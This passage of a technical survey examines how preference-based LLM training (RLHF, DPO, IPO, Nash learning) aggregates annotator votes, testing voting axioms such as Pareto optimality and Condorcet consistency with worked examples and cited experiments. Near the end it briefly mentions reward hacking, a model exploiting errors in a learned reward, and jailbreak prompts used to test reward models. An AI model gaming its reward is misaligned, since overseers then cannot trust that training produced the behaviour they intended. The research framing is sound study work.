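Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, using one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When trained on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When trained on 800 queries, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers,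 its accuracy was below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

Luce's condition explains the reversal. Under it, an annotator who picks a concise answer 40% of the time against one informative answer should pick it only 18% of the time against three. (The paper's figure of two thirds is the ratio between the two choice probabilities, not the probability of the concise answer.) The simulated annotators barely changed their choices when the number of informative answers rose, and the reward model fit these choices by giving concise answers a higher reward. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, so it demonstrates the mechanism in a neural network but doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

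Xu and colleagues suggest converting such feedback into pairwise choices, but whether this helps depends on what annotators report. If they name only a favorite, and developers record it as beating each of the others, the minority's response in the example wins 40 of every 70 comparisons with each majority response, so the fitted gap is again ln(4/3) in the wrong direction. If annotators rank all the responses, as the InstructGPT contractors did, each majority response correctly beats the minority's by 60 to 40, and the majority's responses rank higher.

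Some methods fail even when queries are pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the diversity of people's preferences, uses a response's log-probability as its reward. Suppose the popular category has 10 equally likely responses and the unpopular one has M. In the limit of unlimited data, a 60 to 40 preference for the popular category makes each of its responses 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. The popular category then gets a total probability of 15/(15 + M), which is 13% when M = 100. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, because there are more ways to phrase them. DPO avoids the problem when queries are pairs, because its implicit reward compares each response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the reference policy.

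### When the trained model supplies the responses

Developers often collect new comparisons from the model they are training (on-policy sampling), so μ changes from round to round. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* compares uniform sampling of pairs with a scheme that draws one response from the current policy π and the other uniformly from the rest. With m responses, the second scheme pairs a and b with probability (π(a) + π(b))/(m − 1). If there are ten responses and the policy nearly always gives the same one, each pair containing that response is drawn about 11% of the time, compared with 2% under uniform sampling, and annotators hardly ever see the other pairs.

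On-policy sampling can correct a majority failure. In the running example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the first round puts b first and reduces the probability of c from 33% to 11%. If both responses in each of the next round's comparisons are sampled from this policy, c is below the threshold of a fifth and a moves into first place. A Condorcet winner that dominates the samples also stays first, because it wins half the time against a copy of itself and every other response wins less than half the time against it.

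Without a Condorcet winner, the same feedback can prevent training from settling. If a makes up half the samples in the cycle and b and c a quarter each, the fit ranks c first because c beats a. The next policy produces more of c, which helps b, and more samples of b then help a.

Chen and colleagues analyze this loop for IPO. Let λ be the share of on-policy sampling and let α measure how closely the reference policy follows the current policy, with α = 0 for a fixed reference and α = 1 for one that developers reset every round. If each majority in the cycle exceeds one half by h, and the fixed reference and sampling distributions are uniform, the policy oscillates around equal probabilities whenever

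α² + h²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

For majorities of two thirds, β = 0.1 and fully on-policy sampling, the left side is 0.93 with a fixed reference, so a policy that starts near equal probabilities returns to them. With α = 0.5, the left side is 1.18 and the policy keeps oscillating. A stronger penalty, a more stable reference and some data from a fixed source each make oscillation less likely.

Clear majorities cause the opposite problem. If preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity and developers reset the reference every round, the policy converges to the top response alone. Even a majority of 51 to 49 is enough. With two responses and β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of the more popular response by only about 1.1, but a hundred rounds multiply them by about 22,000. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated. Chen and colleagues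 find similar behavior for DPO.

They simulated the IPO loop on preferences constructed from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of rated responses, using 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Oscillation and concentration increased as theory predicts. However, they did not train a language model, and the cycles came partly from the simulation's design. For each pair, they chose a quality at random, such as helpfulness, and converted the difference in ratings into a preference. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often real annotators produce cycles.

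### Defect or tool

Dependence on which pairs are sampled looks like a defect if the result is supposed to express what annotators want. In the cycle, a developer can get any of three orders by choosing which pair to leave out, without changing anyone's vote. A filter or a new base model can also change which pairs are compared, so the order may change without the developer knowing.

Other papers treat the choice of pairs as something to design. *Enforcing Axioms* points out that voting theorists usually ask for guarantees on every possible dataset, whereas developers can influence the data they train on. For example, it shows that uniform comparison directions restore Pareto optimality. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) starts with a fixed pool of responses, generated before any feedback, and selects the pairs whose labels would most improve the final policy. It contrasts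 this with PILAF, which changes how the model generates responses so that each step on the preference loss also moves toward the true objective. Such choices affect only how quickly training finds the right rewards if preferences fit Bradley–Terry, but if they don't, a design that saves labels may also change which response wins.

The loss in average utility is bounded, at least in one model. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest available average utility to the average utility of the chosen response. If s measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility, the distortion of the Borda count is at most s(1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ), which is close to s when s is large. The proof works for any sampling weights, so bad sampling can't push the distortion above this bound, but changing the weights can still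 change which response is chosen.

The case for using sampling as a tool is weakest when the goal is to restore majority axioms, because a developer who knows the votes well enough to choose a suitable μ could apply a majority rule directly. It is stronger when developers fix the sampling procedure before they see the votes and can defend it for other reasons.

An average win rate requires a distribution of opponents, and it is unclear which distribution is neutral. Uniform sampling from the recorded responses gives extra weight to responses that have near-copies, and uniform sampling from an embedding space depends on which embedding is used. Sampling from the reference policy has a clearer meaning, but two companies with identical annotators and different starting models could then rank the same responses differently.

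Developers can avoid choosing a distribution by looking for the policy that does best against the worst possible distribution. Chen and colleagues interpret Nash learning from human feedback this way. This method trains a policy on pairwise preferences without first fitting a reward. If there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, its solution is a maximal lottery. Fully on-policy IPO with a fixed reference has an equilibrium that approaches a maximal lottery as β becomes small, but when preferences form a cycle, a small β also keeps training from converging to it.

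## Testing axioms on the final policy instead of the reward

For each prompt, a deployed language model samples one response from a lottery (a probability for each possible response) rather than outputting a ranking. Even if the reward function ranks the responses exactly as an axiom requires, the trained model may still often produce a response ranked below the best one.

### Axioms for lotteries

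Probabilistic social choice, which Felix Brandt surveyed in 2017, studies voting rules that output a lottery. Its strict form of Pareto optimality, ex post efficiency, requires that a response get zero probability if every annotator prefers the same other response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses the weak form introduced earlier, which only forbids making the worse response more likely than the better one. In the running example, a lottery with 51% on b and 49% on c would satisfy the weak form but not the strict one.

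Condorcet consistency also has two forms. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both require a Condorcet winner to get all the probability. The weaker form, which is closer to the version for rankings, requires only that the winner be the most likely response.

Standard preference training can't pass the strict tests, which require a bad response to have zero probability. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results, so any response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. In practice, it matters how much probability a bad response keeps and whether a better response ends up more likely than the bad one.

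### How β and the reference policy change the result

The table gives the optimal policy for the five annotators. The last row uses the rewards fitted earlier to majority labels, with a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards.

| Rewards | Reference policy (a, b, c) | β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Uniform | 1 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 10.9% |
| Bradley–Terry | Uniform | 0.1 | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0.00002% |
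| Bradley–Terry | 10%, 10%, 80% | 1 | 21.4% | 29.1% | 49.5% |
| Majority labels | Uniform | 1 | 83.2% | 14.3% | 2.5% |

At β = 1, a model that started from the uniform policy gives response c to about one user in nine, although every annotator prefers b to c. Lowering β to 0.1 practically eliminates c, but it also makes a, the Condorcet winner, rare. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to b. The lottery then satisfies ex post efficiency but violates Condorcet consistency as badly as possible. A weaker penalty makes the policy follow the reward's ranking more closely, whether or not that ranking is good.

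In the third row the rewards still put b above c, but the trained model produces c more often. The reason is that

π(b)/π(c) = [π_ref(b)/π_ref(c)] · exp((r(b) − r(c))/β).

The reward gap between b and c is 1.55, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of b against c by 4.7. If the reference policy favors c by more than 4.7 to 1, the trained policy still favors c. In that case, Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality on the rewards in this example, but the trained policy fails even the weak test.

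At β = 0.1 the factor is about five million. A reference policy can easily outweigh it for two particular long texts, because their log-probabilities need to differ by only 15.5. This is much less likely for two kinds of answer. If all versions of an answer have the same reward, training multiplies their total probability by the same factor as each version's probability. To outweigh the difference in reward, the reference policy would therefore have to produce one kind of answer about five million times as often as the other, and it would then hardly ever have supplied the rarer kind for annotators to compare.

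The reference policy also breaks neutrality, the equal treatment of responses. When the preferences of three equal groups of annotators form a cycle, Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same reward, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. The model's earlier training then determines the result, even though the votes are balanced.

Monotonicity still holds for the final policy, whatever the β and the fixed reference policy. When a response gains support, its fitted reward doesn't fall relative to any other response's, so its odds against every other response don't fall, and neither does its probability. A relative form of Pareto optimality also holds. If b has a higher reward than c, training raises the odds of b against c above their level under the reference policy. This may be the fairer test of preference training, since the reference policy is fixed before that training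 begins. But users see only the final policy, so the improvement matters little to them if c is still more likely than b.

### Payoffs that select the majority winner

Nash learning from human feedback, which approximates a maximal lottery, can pass the strict Condorcet test. It searches for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, where a policy's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer its response to the opponent's. Shi and colleagues replace this share, t, with a function Ψ(t) and ask which functions preserve the majority axioms. They assume that no vote is tied and that there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

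Condorcet consistency holds exactly when Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every share t under one half and at least Ψ(1/2) for every share t over one half. To see why this is enough, suppose a is the Condorcet winner. A policy that always produces a gets at least Ψ(1/2) against any opponent. Any other policy sometimes produces a response that loses to a, so it gets less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent that always produces a. A preference model with inaccurate shares therefore still leads to the Condorcet winner if it gets every majority right and predicts an even split between a response and itself.

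Without a Condorcet winner, a natural target is the Smith set, the smallest nonempty group of responses that all beat every response outside the group. If a, b and c form a cycle and each of them beats d, the Smith set contains a, b and c. A method is Smith consistent if it gives no probability to responses outside the set. For functions that are continuous at one half, Shi and colleagues prove that this takes one more condition:

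Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

The gain from winning a vote by some margin must equal the penalty for losing by the same margin. The share of the vote, t, meets this condition, and so do the log odds, log(t/(1 − t)). The log odds equal the reward gap when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so using them as the payoff extends ordinary RLHF to preferences that the model can't represent. The square of the share always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, but it fails the condition, so it can put probability outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that their predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to one, which can have the same effect.

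A Smith-consistent method of this kind returns only the Condorcet winner when one exists, and mixes several responses when there is none. In the running example, it always returns response a, which two of the five annotators rank last.

### Matching the votes

Xiao and colleagues propose three axioms for lotteries that are meant to preserve diverse preferences. They apply the axioms to probabilities proportional to exp(r), the optimal policy when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

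*Preference matching* requires the odds between any two responses to equal the odds of the vote between them, if some lottery achieves this for every pair. For example, if there are only two responses and the vote is three to two, their probabilities should be 60% and 40%. Such a lottery exists exactly when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the lottery, the rewards log p reproduce every vote share. Conversely, if rewards r reproduce the shares, the lottery has probabilities proportional to exp(r). Maximum likelihood recovers those rewards, so RLHF satisfies the axiom at β = 1. In the running example, the axiom requires nothing because the votes don't fit the model.

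At other values of β, the policy's probabilities no longer match the vote shares. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a vote share p, the optimal policy's odds are (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a vote of 60 to 40 becomes 98 to 2, and a vote of 51 to 49 becomes 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. With a weight of one, this is equivalent to setting β = 1 and using a uniform reference policy. For a language model, that reference policy would be uniform over all texts, most of which are nonsense. The reward model would have to give the nonsense extremely low rewards, although it is unreliable on unfamiliar text.

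*Preference equivalence* requires equal probabilities for two responses that the annotators as a group treat alike. The published definition is too broad. It counts two responses as alike if, after they are exchanged on every ballot, some renaming of responses restores the original profile. Undoing the exchange always does this, so the axiom, taken literally, would require equal probabilities for all responses on every profile. The paper's example of a three-way cycle suggests a better reading. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the same three ballots, so the three responses should be equally likely. RLHF satisfies this version because the renaming doesn't change the likelihood and the fitted rewards are unique up to a constant, though an uneven reference policy can break it. Any anonymous and neutral rule would also satisfy it.

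*Group preference matching* is meant for votes that no single lottery matches. It divides the annotators so that each group's votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, finds the matching lottery for each group and averages the lotteries, weighted by group size. A suitable division always exists, because each annotator can be a group of one. One person's ranking fits the model only as a limit, in which the matching lottery puts all its probability on the person's first choice. In the running example, the average is 60% for a, 40% for b and nothing for c. RLHF makes b the most likely response, so it fails the axiom.

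Different valid divisions of the annotators into groups can give different averages, contrary to what Xiao and colleagues claim. Suppose one annotator ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and another ranks c ≻ b ≻ a. If they form a single group, every pair is tied, so the matching lottery gives each response probability 1/3. If they form two groups, the average gives a and c probability 1/2 each and b probability 0. The published proof assumes that a group's matching lottery is the average of its members' lotteries, which is false here. Always treating each annotator as a separate group makes the axiom well defined. Each response's target probability is then the share of annotators who rank it first, which Xiao and colleagues also suggest as a practical estimate.

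Shi and colleagues asked whether a game could produce a matching lottery. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model and every response has a different reward, the response with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner, so a game with a Condorcet-consistent payoff puts all the probability on it. They also proved an impossibility theorem for games in which a response gets a fixed payoff against itself and the payoff for any other pair is a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. No such game has the target as its unique solution for every possible target. One way around this is to let the payoffs depend on the total number of possible responses, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

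### Policies proportional to first choices

The rule that gives each response a probability equal to its share of first places is called random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing an annotator at random and returning that person's favorite. Unlike the dictatorship in Arrow's theorem, it is anonymous. It is also ex post efficient, because a response that everyone ranks below another is nobody's favorite and so is never returned. Annotators gain nothing by misreporting their favorite, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the rule as its main example of a strategyproof method.

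Pairwise vote shares don't contain enough information to carry it out. The two annotators with opposite rankings above tie on every pair, and so would two annotators with b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b. The favorites are a and c in one case and b and c in the other. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* therefore looks for the best approximation that needs only pairwise shares. It proposes two axioms, writing w(y) for the share of annotators who rank y first:

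- Population-proportional alignment: every response y gets a probability of at least α · w(y), where α is positive and may depend on the profile.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if the annotators who favor y misreport the rest of their rankings, the probability of y is at most γ₁w(y) + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can thus make its favorite certain only if it is the whole population.

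The proposed algorithm computes u(y), the lowest share of votes that y gets against any other response, and makes each response's probability proportional to it. Everyone who ranks y first votes for it in every comparison, so w(y) can't exceed u(y). In the running example, u is 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0 for c, so the policy's probabilities equal the shares of first places. A response that everyone ranks below some other response always has u = 0, so the rule satisfies ex post efficiency. It is also monotonic.

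The approximation is good when the u values add up to little more than one, because each response gets a probability of at least w(y) divided by their sum. For the two opposite rankings, each u is one half, so b gets a third although nobody ranks it first, and a and c get two thirds of their first-place shares. With M responses, the sum is at most M/2, so each response gets at least 2/M of its first-place share. No rule that uses only pairwise vote shares can guarantee more, because if every pairwise vote is tied, some response gets a probability of at most 1/M, and half the annotators may rank it first. A language model can write so many texts that this guarantee is nearly useless, but developers can compute the sum for their own data and see whether the actual guarantee is better.

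Another example in the paper shows how the proposed rule limits manipulation. Suppose 30% of annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 45% rank b ≻ a ≻ c and 25% rank c ≻ a ≻ b. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, RLHF always returns a, the Borda winner. If the 45% falsely rank a last, RLHF always returns b. Under the proposed rule, the same lie raises the probability of b only from 36% to 45%, the group's share of the population. The group still benefits from lying, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

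No rule can satisfy both proportional alignment and the strict form of Condorcet consistency. In the running example, proportional alignment requires giving b some probability, while Condorcet consistency requires giving all of it to a. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* compromises by making probabilities proportional to u · exp(ku), where a larger k (β in the paper) favors the leading response. At k = 10, a gets 92% and b gets 8%. As k grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin, which selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

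The paper tests the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. It measures how often people prefer the policy's movie to a random one. It also divides each movie's probability under the policy by the share of people who rank that movie first, and takes the lowest ratio.

| Method | Win rate against a random movie | Lowest ratio to first-place share |
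|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proposed rule, k = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proposed rule, largest k | 77.8% | 0 |

RLHF has an advantage on the win rate because it favors the Borda winner, which is by definition the movie with the highest average win rate. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favorite movie rose on average by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under the proposed rule with k = 1.

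The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about favorite colors, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated annotators. At k = 0 the lowest ratio was 0.088, compared with 0.0000 for DPO. The exact rule guarantees at least 0.2 with ten responses, so sampling noise or imperfect training must have reduced the ratio to less than half of that. On prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, with GPT-4.1 simulating annotators who differed in the expertise they wanted, the ratio was 0.143 for the rule and 0.132 for DPO. When the annotators differed in preferred style, it was 0.50 for the rule and 0.38 for DPO. GPT-4.1 also sorted the model's responses into groups, and the researchers attribute the blurred trade-off to noise in this step.

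### One winner or a spread of answers

If users resemble the annotators in the running example, a model that always returns a gives 60% of them their favorite response and 40% their least favorite. A model that returns a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time gives 52% their favorite and 24% their least favorite. A model that always returns b gives 40% their favorite and nobody their least favorite. Matching the shares of first places can never give more people their favorite than always returning the most popular response, so it can't be justified by how many people get their favorite.

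The better argument for spreading probability concerns groups. Under a fixed winner, people who prefer b never get it, and millions of users receive the same answer to a question that divides the public. Shi and colleagues cite the objection that a 51% majority shouldn't erase the other 49%. A fixed winner is also fragile, because if support for an answer falls from 51% to 49%, the other answer replaces it everywhere. The penalty in ordinary RLHF softens this effect. At β = 0.1, a 51 to 49 split in preferences becomes only a 60 to 40 split in the policy's answers.

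Spreading responses in proportion to votes works badly when disagreement comes from error. If annotators identify the correct one of two answers 84% of the time, a policy that matches their votes is wrong in 16% of conversations, while one that follows the majority is almost always right. Proportionality can also be unsafe. If 1% of annotators rank a dangerous response first, through carelessness or malice, perfect proportionality requires the model to produce it in 1% of conversations. Developers would have to remove such responses before applying a proportional rule, and they might reasonably let a majority of annotators decide which ones to remove.

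*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* describes two alternatives to a lottery for representing several views, both from research on pluralistic alignment. A model can present the range of reasonable answers in a single response, or adapt to the values of the person it is talking to. If the candidates include a response that explains the cases for both a and b, annotators can vote for it, and a rule that selects one winner may then serve the minority better than a lottery between a and b.

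## Whether the violations matter in practice

The theorems show only that a voting rule fails an axiom on some possible votes. The rule may still satisfy the axiom on nearly all the votes that annotators actually cast. Judging how much the failures matter also requires evidence about how people vote and what else goes wrong in training.

### How often Borda overrules a majority

The running example is the only set of five complete ballots over three responses in which the Borda count ranks another response strictly above a Condorcet winner, apart from versions that rename the responses. The table shows how often such results occur with three responses. In the first two rows, each annotator picks one of the six rankings at random. In the last row, every mix of the six rankings in a large population is equally likely.

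| Annotators | Majorities form a cycle | Borda ties the Condorcet winner with another response | Borda ranks another response above the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5.6% | 8.3% | Never |
| Five | 6.9% | 10.0% | 0.8% |
| Large population | 6.3% | Practically never | 8.3% |

These figures describe assumed votes, and real annotators agree more often than random ballots do. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% for two random rankings. The error rates in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* imply that all five people in the Habermas Machine data agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, compared with 6% for five random rankings.

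High average agreement doesn't rule out a clash between Borda and the majority, because the clash requires near-unanimity on one pair and narrow votes on the others. In a large population with the proportions of the running example, two people agree 52% of the time on each pair that includes a, and always on b and c. Average agreement across the three pairs is therefore 68%, not far from the contractors' rate. Counting these clashes directly would require several people to rank the same responses to each prompt. The Habermas Machine rankings meet this requirement, but Anthropic's public data and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

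### Cycles among many responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. When no vote is tied, a reward function can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Checking for cycles of three responses is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

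Their first theorem uses impartial culture, an old assumption in voting theory that annotators draw their rankings independently, with all rankings equally likely. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

If there are three annotators and the responses are divided into groups of three, each group has a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others. For n responses, the probability that no group has a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(n/3), so a cycle appears at least about 44% of the time with 30 responses and at least about 99.7% of the time with 300. The probability for any particular group of three stays at 1/18. The theorem implies that a large set of responses almost surely contains a cycle somewhere, but it does not imply that a typical comparison belongs to one.

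The second theorem replaces impartial culture with the Luce model, in which every response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator ranks the responses by drawing a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. When all the weights are equal, this is impartial culture. The weights must lie between two fixed positive bounds, and the constants now depend on those bounds and the number of annotators.

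This model makes the result less serious for reward learning than the paper's conclusion suggests. In it, a randomly chosen annotator prefers i to j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards ln λᵢ. Majority preferences in the whole population therefore never form a cycle, and fitting a reward to comparisons from enough annotators recovers the right order. Cycles arise from asking only a few people. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, while 101 annotators do so less than once in a thousand. Such a cycle is a real feature of the annotators' preferences if they are the only people who count, as on a committee, but it is sampling error if they stand in for millions of users.

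How often cycles occur also depends on the weights. If their logarithms are evenly spaced and two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, as the InstructGPT contractors did, three annotators form a cycle over three responses about 0.5% of the time. That is roughly a twelfth of the rate under impartial culture.

Independence is another strong assumption. The Luce model treats a hundred paraphrases of three answers as a hundred separate chances to disagree. If every annotator ranks the paraphrases of each answer next to one another, a cycle can arise only among the three answers or within one group of paraphrases, where it concerns only wording. Some preference structures also rule out cycles. If annotators differed only in their ideal answer length and preferred answers closer to it when ranked by length, an odd number of annotators could never produce a cycle.

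However, the Luce model leaves out the most worrying source of cycles, groups with different values, because all its annotators draw from the same distribution. We can therefore learn little from its cycles about how common cycles between such groups are. The earlier cycle among three equal groups is an example, and adding annotators would not remove it. As evidence that cycles occur in real data, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard, not a dataset of language-model responses.

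They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With m annotators, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is 1/√n for three annotators and close to 1/n for a large odd number. The result still holds if a minority of annotators have arbitrary preferences, provided that more than half follow the Luce model. It also holds when one response has a much higher weight than the rest, because the bounds on the weights let a growing number of rivals outweigh it. Their simulations confirm the rate, but the favored response in those simulations beats each rival at most 62% of the time.

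Cycles do not themselves violate the majority axioms, because PMC requires nothing when the majorities form a cycle and Condorcet consistency requires nothing when there is no Condorcet winner. If the theorem's assumptions did describe real annotators, both axioms would rarely apply to a large set of responses, so a method that fails them would have fewer chances to violate them. Pareto optimality would still apply to every pair of responses that the annotators rank unanimously.

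The loss of a fitted reward can't be used to count cycles either. The agreement cost that Dong and colleagues measured is positive whenever votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, with or without a cycle. The running example has no cycle, but its agreement cost is 0.11 per pair, about twice the value for the cycle with two-thirds majorities.

### Tests on trained models

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how hidden context affects reward models built on language models. Anthropic's public dataset combines labels that favor the more helpful response with labels that favor the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each set separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The model trained on both sets gave the harmful response a higher reward than the safe one much more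 often than the model trained only on harmlessness labels did. A version that estimated a range of rewards for each response and scored the response by the low end made fewer such mistakes.

The experiment supports the general concern that one reward can hide a conflict between two objectives, but it is weaker evidence about voting axioms. The models were trained on different prompts as well as different labels, so the gap between them isn't due to the aggregation rule alone. The researchers also tested only the reward models, not assistants trained with them.

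Later experiments isolate the aggregation step better but are narrow in other ways. The Oppenheimer test by Xu and colleagues and the Paris test by Procaccia and colleagues each used one prompt and simulated annotators. Sana and colleagues used real comparisons. Their Soft Panel weighting greatly changed whose votes counted but changed the model's behavior only slightly, beating ordinary training 52.0% of the time.

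None of these is a large-scale test of the axioms. Such a test would need several complete ballots for each of many prompts and two models that differ only in how training combines those ballots. New annotators would then have to rank both models' answers to prompts not used in training. With only one label per prompt, nobody could tell whether a model went against the majority because of how training combined the labels or because it predicted the majority's preference incorrectly.

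### Reasons to discount the axioms

The most common practical objection is that developers usually have only one label for each pair, so there is no recorded majority to overrule. Xiao and colleagues explain the success of RLHF this way, but their result applies only to the recorded labels, not to the preferences of people who might have labeled the pairs differently.

Where developers do collect several labels, Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects deliberately keep only the majority's choice before fitting a reward, treating the rest as noise. This step looks like data cleaning, but with separate rewards it changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. The majority axioms then hold on the training responses, but a minority of 49% counts for no more than a minority of 1%.

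Another objection is that unanimity becomes rare as the number of annotators grows. If 95% of people prefer one response, a sample of 40 is unanimous 13% of the time and a sample of 100 only 0.6% of the time. Pareto optimality, the axiom whose failure is hardest to defend, would then almost never apply to a large group. Halpern and colleagues answer that unanimity need not be common for the axiom to be worth studying. A method that violates it ignores the strongest agreement annotators can express and does worse than every standard voting rule.

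*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* gives a more practical answer, for a setting where the voters are a few written principles. Three principles would all agree on a quarter of all pairs of responses even if they were statistically unrelated. A violation can occur with only two weighted principles and four responses.

This argument is strongest when developers use a short list of principles and collect a separate label for each one. Ten unrelated principles would all agree on only one pair in 512, and a list containing two principles that always conflict would never be unanimous. If a language model instead reads the whole list and returns a single label, there are no separate labels to combine. Any trade-off between principles then happens inside that model, and a guarantee about the reward-model loss doesn't cover it.

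Other errors may also be much larger than these violations. Dong and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on how a learned reward diverges from the true reward as training optimizes the learned one more strongly. A model can exploit such errors, which is called reward hacking. Optimization is also imperfect. The DPO-trained models that Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested ordered fewer than half of their validation pairs correctly by raw probability. A reversed unanimous pair with a reward gap of 0.018, as in the six-response example, hardly matters compared with such failures.

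The majority failures are harder to dismiss as small. In the running example the gap is 0.305, which multiplies the odds of b against a by 21 at β = 0.1. More data and better optimization should reduce ordinary errors, but here they bring the model closer to b, because favoring b minimizes the loss. Improving the rest of the pipeline therefore makes the aggregation rule more important. How much more depends on how many prompts have votes like these, which is hard to measure with one label per pair.

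Developers now do much of their training without preference comparisons. If a program can check whether a proof or a piece of code is correct, nobody needs to compare answers. Lambert treats such training as a separate stage from preference fine-tuning, so the axioms remain relevant only to preference fine-tuning. Programs cannot check tone, political questions or the limits of acceptable help in this way.

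Rubrics, which score a response on several criteria and add up the weighted scores, are an intermediate case. If every weight is positive, a response that does better on all the criteria gets a higher total, so Pareto optimality holds without any fitting. The weights still determine whether two minor criteria can together outweigh a major one. If developers train a restricted reward model to imitate the rubric, that model may again rank one response above another that is better on every criterion.

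### Whether these are the right axioms

A reward model has to score unseen responses for people who never served as annotators. Dai and Fleisig therefore restate unanimity to cover the whole population and all possible responses, and they add a margin ε. If every person values a above a′ by more than ε, the learned reward for a must also exceed the learned reward for a′ by more than ε.

With the margin, some of the violations in the theorems would no longer count. In the six-response example, with annotator vectors (1, 4) and (−1, 0), all five annotators value c′ above c by only 0.1, while the larger group values a above b by 1. The reversal of c′ and c would count as a violation with ε = 0.05 but not with ε = 0.2. But a margin requires everyone's rewards to be on a common scale, which rankings don't provide. Multiplying an annotator's vector by ten makes every gap ten times as large without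 changing any of her choices.

Dai and Fleisig doubt that every classical axiom is worth translating. Resolvability, which forbids ties, has no clear purpose when the goal is a score instead of a winner. They consider strategic voting less pressing than in elections, partly because there are so many possible responses. They cite a result by Hardt and colleagues in which around 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change a trained classifier substantially. At a company with 40 contractors, 10% is four people, so the result is less reassuring there than for a public website with a million votes.

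A deeper problem is that the axioms can prevent training from distorting annotators' choices but can't correct choices that misrepresent what people want. Dai and Fleisig describe annotators whose labels give some features too much weight. Someone may like longer answers but care far more about avoiding gender stereotypes. If all the annotators nevertheless choose a longer answer with stereotypes over a shorter one without them, out of habit, Pareto optimality requires the model to repeat their mistake.

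PMC is itself flawed because a tiny change in the vote can reverse what it requires. *Enforcing Axioms* raises this objection for two groups of nearly equal size that share a linear reward. With only two responses, the effect of such a change depends on the loss. As support for a rises from 49% to 51%, the Bradley–Terry reward gap moves from −0.04 to 0.04. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of a, relative to the reference policy, then rise from about 0.67 to 1.5. With majority labels and a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared rewards, the gap jumps from −2.13 to 2.13, and the relative odds rise from about one two-billionth to two billion.

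Sampling makes such a jump hard to defend. If 51% of a population prefers a, the majority in a random sample of 101 people is wrong about 42% of the time. Two companies that each hired such a sample would find opposite majorities almost half the time. If they trained on majority labels, each company's model would almost always give the answer its own sample preferred.

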